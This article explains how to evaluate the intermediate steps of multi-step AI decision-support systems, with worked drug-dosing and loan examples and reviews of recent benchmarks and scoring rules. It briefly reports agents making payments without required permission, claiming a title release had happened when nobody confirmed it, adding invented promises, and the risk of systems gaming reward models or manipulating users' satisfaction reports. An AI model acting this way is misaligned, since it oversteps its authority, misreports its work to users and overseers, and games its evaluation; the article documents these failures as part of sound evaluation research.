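# Evaluating intermediate steps in multi-step AI decision-support systems

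## Steps, outcomes and two ways of judging a decision-support system

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps someone reach a decision, such as a doctor choosing a drug dose or a bank officer deciding on a loan. Older systems often did one thing, such as warning that two drugs interact. Many newer ones work through a sequence of steps in which they gather data, pick a rule or formula, calculate, interpret the number and recommend something. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, often runs these steps. An evaluator can judge such a system by its result or by the steps that produced it. These judgments can differ, because a system can reach the right answer through a mistake or work carefully and still get a bad outcome.

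### Two pipelines

Take a blood-thinning drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. In a patient with weak kidneys the drug builds up, so prescribers lower the dose. A system that sets the dose has to choose a formula for estimating kidney function, extract the values that the formula needs from the patient's record, do the calculation, and apply a dosing band, which is a rule that gives everyone within a range of estimates the same dose. One long-used formula, Cockcroft–Gault, estimates how much blood plasma the kidneys clear of creatinine (a waste product from muscle) each minute:

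clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the estimated creatinine clearance is about 35 mL/min. If the rule is full dose at 50 or above, half dose from 30 up to 50, and no drug below 30, she gets half the dose. Real bands differ from drug to drug.

The loan pipeline starts with an applicant's payslips and credit file. The system extracts income and debts, then divides monthly debt payments by monthly income before tax to get the debt-to-income ratio. Someone who earns $5,000 and owes $1,900 a month has a ratio of 38%. A scoring model combines the ratio with other facts about the applicant into a score that estimates the chance of repayment. The system approves the loan if the score clears the lender's cutoff and declines it otherwise.

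A *step* is one unit of work whose result a later unit uses, such as extracting the creatinine value or computing the ratio. The *trajectory* is the full ordered record of the steps on one case, including any calls to outside tools such as a calculator or a database, and the final output. Some steps are also *intermediate decisions*, because they narrow what later steps or people can do. Dividing 1,900 by 5,000 hardly does this, but computing the credit score does, because an application that scores below the cutoff fails unless somebody overrides it. Choosing the formula is also an intermediate decision, because it determines which values the system looks for.

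*Process-based evaluation* judges a system by the quality of its steps. *Outcome-based evaluation* judges it by its final answer, or by what later happens to the patient or customer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper on how AI systems learn from feedback, formalizes the distinction. It represents a trajectory as a series of situations and actions and gives each action h a reward r_h. With process supervision, the learner receives every r_h. With outcome supervision, it receives only the total, R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H. The notation is useful, but a sum describes the dosing pipeline poorly, because one misread creatinine can make the dose wrong even when the other three steps are correct.

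### Two senses of "outcome"

Computer scientists usually use "outcome" to mean the system's final answer, such as "half dose" or "approve", which a grader can immediately compare with a reference answer. Doctors and bank risk managers more often mean what happens afterwards, such as whether a patient bleeds or has a stroke, or whether a borrower repays. These results can take months or years to appear and depend on much besides the system. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* treats the reference decision and the patient outcome as separate measures and proposes assessing the quality of the visible reasoning as well.

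With outcome in the later sense, sound or unsound steps can each go with a good or a bad one:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sound steps** | The system reads income and debts correctly, computes 38%, scores the applicant above the cutoff and approves. The borrower repays. | The system does exactly the same for a second applicant with the same figures. That borrower loses a job the next year and defaults. |
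| **Unsound steps** | The system picks up last year's creatinine, 1.1, when the current value is 1.2. It estimates 39 instead of 35. Both fall in the half-dose band, and the patient does well. | The system again picks up last year's 1.1, but this patient's current value is 1.6. The true estimate is 27, so she should not have the drug at all. She takes half the dose and bleeds. |

In each row, the system did the same thing in both cases. In the bottom row, the fault was present both times, but the wide dosing band hid it in the first case. A hospital that counts only bleeds would record the first patient as a success and discover the stale lab value only after the second patient bled. In the top row, the one default happened because the borrower lost a job, so a lender would be wrong to blame the system for it.

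Evaluators who look only at steps can also miss flaws in the standard they judge by. Suppose that borrowers with this score default twice as often as the scoring model predicted. Then the model or the cutoff is wrong, even though every step on every application followed the lender's policy. Evaluators can only judge a step sound by the standard they hold at the time, and they need outcomes, usually many of them, to see that the standard is wrong.

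### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers first faced these questions when evaluating human doctors. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 1966; reprinted 2005) describes how to assess care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting of care, including facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what clinicians do, from taking a history to operating. Outcome is recovery, restored function or survival.

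Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care", but gave reasons not to rely on them alone. Many things other than care affect whether a patient recovers. Some outcomes take decades to appear. Poor aggregate results also don't show where care went wrong. Judgments of process are "less stable and less final", but they may be more relevant to whether doctors practised medicine properly, which is what an assessor wants to know. Donabedian also doubted that means and ends can be cleanly separated, and suggested treating them as an unbroken chain in which each intermediate end is the means to a further one. The clearance estimate of 35 is one such intermediate end.

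The article describes how an investigator named Lembcke rechecked the diagnostic reports at a hospital whose pathologist had found uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, in 60 to 65% of tissue scrapings. The true figure was between 5 and 8%. A doctor there could reason faultlessly from a report and treat a condition the patient did not have. According to Donabedian, whether that doctor performed well depends on whether the assessor is judging the logic of the doctor's actions or their validity. Anyone grading the dosing system's arithmetic on an outdated creatinine value faces the same choice. Medicine never fully settled how to balance the two approaches, and *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (1979) described a growing controversy over whether process or outcome measures quality better.

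Bank supervisors developed a similar pair of checks for statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, had guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and issued general guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve in 2011, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text, though it does not cover generative or agentic AI. It keeps the earlier components of validation, according to the software vendor Domino. Validators examine a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data, and conduct outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with real-world results. For the loan pipeline, they would check whether the score uses sensible inputs and then whether borrowers default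 about as often as it predicted. Reviewing conceptual soundness is similar to process-based evaluation, but it examines how people built the model rather than how the model handled a particular applicant.

The comparison of step-level with answer-level feedback for language models dates from 2022 and 2023. The models in those studies are long out of date, but the vocabulary and much of the method are still in use. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used grade-school word problems to compare models trained only on whether the final number was right with models trained on full worked solutions. The two groups gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% against 22.3%. Human raters then checked solutions that had reached the correct answer, and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from answer-trained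 models and 11.4% of those from the other group. The raters disagreed often enough to make the size of that gap uncertain.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It got from six masks a day to the right answer, 12, by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Someone checking only the final answer would have missed this error. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback suits other tasks. They expected the two kinds of feedback to differ more outside mathematics, because a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the score, for example when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

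*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) revisited the comparison, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a trajectory, and compared it with a model trained on final answers. They used each model to choose the best of many candidate solutions to a problem. With the process reward model, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

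The training data for the two models differed in size and selection, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison on smaller models with identical data, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step-level feedback again gave better results. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a single step rated at 0.1 limits the whole solution's score to 0.1 or less. Multiplying suits a chain like the dosing pipeline better than adding up rewards does.

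Process reward models have since become a central component in training and running reasoning systems, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The trade-off between outcome and step feedback remains. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome feedback as sparse but reliable, provided the check of the answer is trustworthy. Step feedback is denser, but it comes from a trained model that can be biased and that the system under training can learn to exploit.

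### From giving advice to carrying out a sequence

For most of this history, decision-support systems produced something for a person to weigh. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly built *agents*, systems that plan, act, observe the results and adjust until they finish a task or hand it over. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, give the example of a colonoscopy referral. A generative assistant might draft a scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, make contact, book a slot and send the preparation instructions, involving a person only if it flags a problem. The earlier steps have then already affected the patient before anyone reviews the final result.

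*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides this range into five levels: informational support, advisory support, execution that a human confirms, bounded delegated action and adaptive autonomous management. At the advisory level, the dosing system would suggest half the dose. At the next level, it would prepare the order and wait for a clinician to authorise it. At the delegated level, it would release the order without anyone approving that case, so a dose based on the stale creatinine value would reach the patient.

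In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, and relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. For many of these systems, evaluators therefore have little evidence about what happens to patients and rely mostly on the sequence of steps the system took.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article in *PLOS Medicine*, that tests have to change accordingly. A typical medical benchmark (a standard set of test cases) pairs a fixed input with one reference answer, which works for reading a scan. An agent investigating abdominal pain in an emergency department uses the history to choose blood tests and the blood results to guide imaging. A benchmark of this kind works badly there because more than one route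 through the case is safe. Some failures, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering unnecessary tests, also don't show in the final diagnosis. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues do not regard a correct diagnosis reached through excessive or misordered interventions as clinically equivalent to an efficient workup.

They would score an agent on whether it takes sensible actions at the right point, avoids unsafe ones such as recommending a treatment without checking contraindications, and avoids wasting resources. They want panels of clinicians to define a range of acceptable practice rather than a single correct trajectory, drawing on guidelines, simulated patients and observed care. For the dosing pipeline, such a panel might accept more than one kidney formula for a given drug but never a year-old creatinine result. They expect such benchmarks to be expensive to build and warn that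 agents could learn to score well on them without becoming more useful in the clinic.

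## How acceptable steps add up to a wrong result

A panel that refused year-old creatinine results would have caught the stale lab value in the earlier dosing example. Other wrong results are harder to trace because every step passes the check an evaluator applies to it, so later steps have no outright error to inherit. These checks usually cover one step and its inputs, such as whether the system copied a number or did the arithmetic correctly, and don't test whether the steps fit together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how AI agents fail, describes agents that get most individual tool calls right, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, and still fail the task as a whole.

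### True values that do not belong together

Suppose the dosing system has a patient of 80 who now weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. Her clearance is:

(140 − 80) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.0) × 0.85 = 42.5 mL/min

Her chart also contains an older weight, 66 kg, and an older creatinine, 0.9. If the system picks those up instead, it gets:

(140 − 80) × 66 ÷ (72 × 0.9) × 0.85 = 51.9 mL/min

With an illustrative cut-off of 50 between the reduced and the full dose, she should get the reduced dose, but the system gives her the full one. Someone checking the steps would find 66 and 0.9 in the record, the right formula, correct arithmetic and a result above 50. With only one of the old values, the system would still have chosen the reduced dose, since either one combined with the current value of the other gives a clearance of about 47. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the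 blood thinner rivaroxaban uses a similar cut-off for patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, setting 20 mg a day above 50 and 15 mg at or below it.

An age limit on inputs would not necessarily prevent this error. North Yorkshire CCG's *DOAC Safety Prescribing Focus* (2024), a bulletin from a local National Health Service (NHS) body in England, recommends a creatinine from the last 3 months and a weight from the last 12. If the patient's old creatinine were ten weeks old and her old weight eleven months old, both would be within the limits and the system would still arrive at 51.9. NHS North East London's *Calculating renal function (creatinine clearance) when monitoring Direct Oral Anticoagulants (DOACs)* (2024) is stricter and specifies blood results from the last month, so the same extraction would pass in one part of England and fail in another.

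The North Yorkshire bulletin also describes a real death. Clinicians in primary care had doubled a patient's dose of edoxaban, another blood thinner, from 30 to 60 mg. They relied on a year-old clearance calculated from a two-year-old weight. Staff later weighed the patient at under 60 kg, which called for the lower dose, but clinicians missed several chances to return to it. The patient died from complications of a brain bleed, and a specialist concluded that the higher dose may have made the bleed larger.

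Mismatched dates are probably common in the records that an automated system would read. *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing* (Homan, Seeley and colleagues, 2024) covers the records of about 430,000 patients in England taking these drugs. In the preceding 12 months, 94.3% had a coded creatinine result but only 72.8% had a coded weight. A program that takes the latest entry of each kind would therefore often combine a recent creatinine result with an old weight.

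Units can cause the same kind of error. If an extraction step returns "132" from a chart kept in pounds and the next step treats it as kilograms, the patient's calculated clearance is 93.5, an unremarkable number. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists wrong time-points and missed unit conversions among the common errors in language models' medical calculations.

Suppose an applicant in the loan pipeline pays $1,900 a month on debts. Her monthly pay was $5,200 until four months ago, when it fell to $4,000. Her 12-month average is $4,800, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 39.6%. On her current income, the ratio is 47.5%. An illustrative limit of 43% lies between the two, so the system would approve her only if it used the average. (US rules once used 43% to define a protected class of mortgage, but a final rule in the Federal Register (2020) replaced it with thresholds based on price.) Averaging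 is sensible for someone whose income goes up and down, but here it compares this month's debts with pay she no longer receives. An age limit on payslips wouldn't help, because all of hers are recent.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between actions. Four recent models each attempted 50 simulated banking tasks eight times. In one task, the models had to credit a customer for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they credited amounts that already had the fees deducted, then charged the fees again. They could correctly have credited the net amount with no separate charge, or credited the gross amount and then charged the fees. Most of these attempts left the customer $344.20 short.

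*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents analysing hospital records tied their evidence to the right patient and then to the right episode, such as a particular admission or intensive care stay. Of 1,010 runs, 899 passed the patient check, but only 59 also passed the episode check. In most of these runs, the agent had the right person's data from the wrong time. The researchers chose tasks that had proved difficult, so agents may do much better in ordinary use. *ESL-Bench* (2026) also describes wrong time windows as a systematic error among language models that use tools to query health records.

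### Tolerances and lost uncertainty

The dosing example gives a wrong result even if the grader ignores how old the inputs are. The old weight is 10% too high and the old creatinine is 10% too low, so a grader who accepts extracted numbers within 10% of the correct value would pass both. But the formula multiplies by weight and divides by creatinine, so the errors compound and the calculated clearance is 22% too high (1.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.22).

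Tightening the tolerance to 5% still permits an overestimate of about 10.5%, enough to push a true clearance of 46 over the cut-off of 50. Doses are set in bands, so such errors don't change the dose for patients whose clearance is far from 50. A system can therefore have a small average error and still give the wrong dose to many patients near the cut-off.

Cut-offs also discard information. Prescribers can calculate clearance with a patient's actual, ideal or adjusted weight, which gives a range of results. Where the results cross or come close to a level that may change the dose, the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service tells prescribers to follow any local guidance, or otherwise to consider the full clinical picture, including the trend in kidney function and the consequences of giving too much or too little. If the calculating step passes on only the label "above 50", a later step can't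 follow this advice.

Acceptable steps can also add up to a wrong result when a system turns probabilities into labels. Suppose it concludes from a scan that pneumonia is 80% likely, then picks a bacterial cause that is 80% likely given pneumonia, and then an antibiotic that is 80% likely to work against that cause. Each choice may be the best available, but the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the system recorded only "pneumonia" and the name of the bacterium for the first two steps, without their probabilities, a doctor sees only the 80% for the antibiotic.

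A system can also misstate whether something has happened yet. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had asked a colleague to release the bank's claim on a truck's title. In one attempt, it told the customer that the claim "is being released". In another, it wrote that the claim "has been released", although nobody had confirmed the release.

### One false assumption behind several steps

A second check adds much less protection if it depends on the same fact as the first. Suppose two checks each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same wrong weight, as many as one in ten could get past both.

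Edoxaban appears to have two separate safeguards. *Factors influencing the inappropriate dosing of rivaroxaban and edoxaban* gives dosing criteria under which prescribers should halve the dose if clearance is between 15 and 50 or if the patient weighs 60 kg or less. The 80-year-old meets both criteria with her current clearance of 42.5 and weight of 60 kg, but neither with her old chart values of 51.9 and 66 kg. The old weight defeats the second safeguard directly and helps to defeat the first by raising the calculated clearance.

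Sometimes the assumption is built into a tool. NHS England's *consensus statement on CrCl calculation for DOACs* (2019) warned that some calculators in family doctors' software switch automatically to ideal body weight when a patient weighs more than 120% of it, which makes the creatinine clearance (CrCl) estimate unreliable for direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs). An agent that checks its answer by calling the same calculator again will get the same number. Homan and colleagues found that the calculators still differed in the weight they used, and that England had no national agreement on which weight was right.

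*Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* reports that the formula's developers worked mainly with men under 70 who had stable kidney function and near-ideal weight, and used older laboratory methods. If a patient's kidneys are failing over a few days, a system can use today's creatinine, calculate correctly and apply the right band, but all of those steps still depend on kidney function being stable. System developers can't simply switch to a newer formula, because drug labels still rely on this one.

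### Steps that nobody took

A third criterion for halving the edoxaban dose is treatment with certain other drugs, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. A system could extract a current weight and creatinine, calculate the clearance and apply the clearance band without opening the medication list. A grader checking its steps would find them all correct.

Rupawalla's results suggest that omissions are frequent even in capable models. On tasks that required no further input from the user, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the actions it required in 173 of them. On nine tasks where the agent needed permission before moving money, it made a payment in 255 attempts, 31 of them without permission. The calculation was sometimes right in those 31 attempts.

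### Settling early on one hypothesis

In diagnosis, missing steps often follow from an early guess. A system that has settled on pneumonia will order tests that make sense for pneumonia but may never order the scan that would reveal a clot in the lung. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark built on intensive-care records, found that agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments before ruling out reasons not to give them. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) also lists premature closure, where a model commits to a diagnosis too soon, among five recurring failures in 15 models.

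In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) required models to request the information that most medical benchmarks supply at the start. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and tested 32 models on them in three rounds, from a first outpatient visit to long-term treatment planning. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

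The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Average requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the third. Models that gathered more of the available information also tended to score higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that requesting more information would have improved the weaker models' scores, since more capable models may be better at both gathering information and using it. The measure of information gathered also counts pointless and crucial tests equally.

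Early mistakes tended to last. In 323 runs, the first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these (65.6%) the model still had no fully correct diagnosis in the third round. This was partly because the third round had a stricter standard, requiring the exact subtype of the disease. About half of the runs that began with a fully correct diagnosis also ended without one, mostly because the model named the right disease but not the subtype. Models differed widely in how often they recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight wrong or partly right first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

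Braitsch and colleagues also used an *automated judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, to score the written reasoning of the 17 models that revealed it in full. On a scale used for doctors' clinical reasoning, 91% of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning scored at least 6 out of 10, the threshold for high quality. Mean accuracy across all 32 models was 56%. The judge found a reasoning error in only 8.8% of the pieces. It assessed errors against the information the model had at the time, and it did not count incomplete investigations as errors because the researchers measured those separately. A model could therefore reason well from the results it had, earn a high score, and still be wrong because of a test it never requested.

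*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) offers a way to reveal such gaps by treating each diagnosis a model proposes as creating obligations. A model that suggests a clot in the lung must then look for imaging evidence, assess the patient's risk and consider other causes of breathlessness. Cao and Chen drew up profiles of these obligations, with physician review, from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease. Their program compares a model's trajectory with the profile for each disease the model has proposed and marks every obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If a test result is missing, the program leaves the obligation unresolved rather than treating the result as negative.

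The evaluation used 188 complex respiratory cases that unfold in three stages. A model received results only for the medical tests it had ordered, so a poor early plan limited what it could learn later. In a *rollout*, where each step receives the system's own earlier results, including any errors, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 0.30. Its accuracy rose to 0.36 when specialists supplied the first list of possible diagnoses and the first test plan, and to 0.88 when they also supplied the second list and plan. This last setting is a *gold context*, in which each step receives correct results for all earlier steps. The other models followed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.20 to 0.56 in the rollout and 0.71 to 0.89 in the gold context. The difference between the two settings probably overstates the damage done by the models' own intermediate steps, because a specialist's second list may come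 close to giving away the answer.

Cao and Chen then let the program intervene by adding missing tests or neglected diagnoses and removing diagnoses that the evidence contradicted. An automated judge scored the results from 0 to 1:

| GPT-5.5, with images | Without VeriDx | With VeriDx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revising the diagnosis after new evidence | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Planning tests | 0.24 | 0.64 |
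| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Grounding and transparency of the reasoning | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Without the program, GPT-5.5 justified its conclusions fairly well but planned its tests badly, much as in the blood-cancer study. Part of the gain in test planning follows from the design, since the program adds the tests that guidelines require and the judge gives credit for including them. The smaller gain in final diagnosis is better evidence that the obligations matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 improved in similar ways. Cao and Chen acknowledge that the language model used to extract claims and check whether the evidence meets each obligation can misread a contradiction and mark the wrong thing as settled.

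### What a step-by-step grader can see

A grader who scores one step at a time can catch some of these failures, but most become visible only when someone compares steps across the whole trajectory.

| Failure | Scoring one step at a time | Checking the whole trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing step | There is nothing to score. | Visible with a list of required steps. |
| Inputs from different times or units | Visible if an input breaks a limit on age or has the wrong unit. Hidden if each input is acceptable alone. | Visible by comparing the dates and units of everything that enters a calculation. |
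| Accumulated tolerances | Every step passes. | Visible by recalculating from the exact source values. |
| Lost uncertainty | Visible at the step that replaced a range or probability with a label. Later steps look sound. | Visible by comparing the final decision with the original range. |
| Early settling | Each test fits the working diagnosis. | Visible by looking for alternatives that nothing has ruled out. |
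| Shared false assumption | Every step passes if the grader makes the same assumption. | Often still hidden. Someone may have to weigh the patient again. |

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how an automated judge's ability to detect faults depends on the information it is given. He took correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. Given the full trajectory and instructions to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

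It did so with a short written procedure that set out every required step. Hospitals and banks rarely have one that complete, and clinical omissions seem much harder to grade. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), automated judges' completeness scores barely correlated with clinicians' scores (about 0.12). Mohammadi's judge also missed most invented promises, catching only 9 of the 50 cases in which the final reply contained one, although it could see every step that failed to support the promise.

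A grader can also miss timing errors even when it has the whole record. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), human reviewers of 52 clinical notes found 175 cases where a system had tied a standing fact, such as a medicine the patient took before admission, to the time of admission. An automated judge missed 169 of them. The judge counted 602 timing errors in total and the reviewers counted 608, so comparing the totals would not have revealed the problem.

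A check on the final state helps only if it tests the right condition. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, allowing for other assets that each had received. In 15 of 32 attempts, the payments totaled exactly $40,000, but one partner got $165 too much at the expense of the other two, an error that only a check of each partner's share would have caught. In those attempts, the agent had read all the asset values correctly but apparently left an unpaid $275 debt out of the division.

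## Scoring each step against a reference

Step-level evaluation checks each step in a trajectory against a known correct result. The evaluator divides the task into steps, writes down the correct result for each, sets a tolerance, and combines the step scores into a score for the case. Each of these choices can change which system scores highest.

### Dividing the task and writing references

Medical calculations are a convenient place to start because they have few steps, most of which have a definite answer. MedCalc-Bench, a public benchmark from 2024, pairs patient notes with requests for a number, such as an estimate of kidney function or a risk score. Its original grading covered only the final answer. *From Scores to Steps* splits each task into choosing a formula, extracting the patient's values, doing the arithmetic and stating the answer. The references are a library of formulas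 for 55 medical calculators and a list of the correct values for each patient. A model passes the extraction step only if it gets every required value right.

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a similar division for finance. Its 3,350 questions cover 234 indicators, such as price-to-earnings ratios and inflation rates, in the US and Chinese markets. One question asks for IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. An agent has to work out the formula, find six figures on the web, calculate three ratios and report the smallest. Each question has a reference formula, a table of raw data, a table of calculated values and a final answer.

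The two evaluations treat arithmetic differently. The medical one gives its automated judge only the model's own working, so correct arithmetic on a wrong input passes. In the financial one, Yang and colleagues compare the calculated values with the reference table, so a wrong input usually makes the calculation wrong too. If the dosing system read a weight of 66 kg instead of 60 and then calculated correctly, it would fail only extraction under the medical method, but both extraction and calculation under the financial one. Judging a step on its own inputs is better for locating the fault, while comparing it with the reference shows whether the number is safe to use.

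Open-ended tasks need a different kind of reference, such as a list of criteria for what a response should and should not contain. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items, including the interpretation of real laboratory reports. Physicians broke the expected responses into 6,411 criteria, each covering a single point. They linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a guideline or other vetted document. If a guideline changes, evaluators can find the criteria that depend on it and revise them.

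### Setting tolerances

In one MedCalc-Bench case, a man with very high blood sugar has a measured sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527. High glucose lowers the sodium concentration, and the question asks for a corrected value using a named equation:

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25

A model used 0.016 instead of 0.024 and left out the subtraction, which gave 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43. The benchmark's original tolerance of 5% allows anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so the answer passed. Comparing the model's formula with the reference reveals both mistakes.

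*From Scores to Steps* sets a tolerance of ±0.005 for answers with two or more decimal places and ±0.05 for answers with one, so a model can make the test easier by reporting fewer decimals. The automated judge's written instructions are looser than this rule because they allow final answers rounded to the nearest whole number. Yang and colleagues apply tolerances such as 0.01 or 0.001 to each cell of a table. They then divide the number of correct cells by the number of cells in the reference table, so a missing figure counts as an error.

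The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to whether it matters. As in the earlier dosing example, an answer within 5% can still lead to the wrong dose for a patient near a cut-off. For a patient whose true clearance is 35.42, an answer of 35.3 would fail the tighter rule without changing the dose. Evaluators of a dosing system could score the number's accuracy separately from whether it falls in the right dosing band.

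### Judging a step by what the system could have known

Suppose the dosing system runs at 9 a.m. and uses the latest creatinine in the chart, 1.2. At noon the laboratory reports a result of 1.6. With hindsight, the morning dose was too high, but the system had extracted the right value. If an evaluator marked the extraction wrong, the score would partly measure luck. If the 1.6 had already been in the chart at 9 a.m. and the system had failed to open it, the extraction would have been wrong.

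A sensible rule is to grade each step on the information the system had or could have obtained at that point. If evaluators considered only the information it had, a model could score well after failing to order a crucial test, as was possible in the blood-cancer study. Evaluators can apply the rule by freezing the record at the time of each step. In finance, they also have to record the date of their reference data, because statistical offices revise figures and companies restate accounts.

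Some tests present a case in stages and score each answer against a reference for that stage. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, asking questions in sequence as each case progressed. An early question asks for the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. If the answer key lists several conditions, a model that names only the final diagnosis does not get full credit.

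Sometimes a model is right to stop without answering. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found MedCalc-Bench questions that nobody could answer properly from the note, such as one asking for the high-glucose sodium correction in a patient whose blood sugar was low. They changed the reference for these questions to "not available" and gave credit to models that declined to answer. Without that change, a model would have to invent a missing value or misuse a formula to score a point.

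### Conditional correctness and first errors

A plain pass rate for each step can mislead, because a later step may fail only as a result of an earlier one. *Conditional correctness* avoids this by counting only the cases in which everything before the step was right:

CC_i = P(step i is right | steps 1 to i − 1 are right)

The *first-error rate* starts from the failed cases and gives the share in which a particular step was the first to go wrong:

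FE_i = P(steps 1 to i − 1 are right and step i is wrong | at least one step is wrong)

Suppose the dosing system handles 100 cases and gets every step right in 63 of them:

| Step | Cases with no earlier error | Right | Conditional correctness | First-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose formula | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| Extract values | 90 | 72 | 80% | 18 of 37 (49%) |
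| Calculate | 72 | 63 | 87.5% | 9 of 37 (24%) |
| Choose dose | 63 | 63 | 100% | 0 of 37 (0%) |

Multiplying the conditional correctness of the four steps gives the share of cases with no errors: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.875 × 1 = 0.63. First-error rates add up to 100%, so they show where failures begin but not how good each step is. If developers fixed extraction completely and nothing else changed, the calculation step's first-error rate would rise from 24% to about 53%, even though its conditional correctness would still be 87.5%.

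### Combining the scores

Suppose two dosing systems each handle 100 four-step cases. System A gets every step right in 60 cases. In the other 40, it rounds the clearance badly but still chooses the right dose, so one step in four is wrong. System B gets every step right in 80 cases. In the other 20, it chooses the right formula but retrieves another patient's weight, so the clearance is wrong and the dose is dangerously high.

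| Rule | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all steps | **90%** | 85% |
| All steps must pass | 60% | **80%** |
| Average of all steps, with zero for any case that has a safety-critical failure | **90%** | 80% |

Averaging gives partial credit and uses more of the record, but good steps can offset a dangerous one. If system B had gone wrong only at the final step in its 20 bad cases, its average would be 95%, higher than system A's, but its score under the safety rule would still be 80%. Requiring every step to pass suits a chain in which any error spoils the result, but it penalizes a small rounding error as heavily as an overdose.

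Zhao and colleagues combine weights with a safety rule. Physicians gave each criterion a weight that reflected its clinical importance and the harm an error could do. The score for a set of cases is:

score = points earned in cases with no safety-critical error ÷ points available in all cases

Weights alone would not be enough, because a model could make up for a dangerous recommendation with points earned elsewhere in the same case. The safety rule prevents this, but only for errors listed in advance. Zhao and colleagues' list includes altering a reported value, misusing a threshold and treating an untested value as a valid input.

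Rao and colleagues use a geometric method called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions as the corners of a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the shape are a₁ to a₅, this works out as:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

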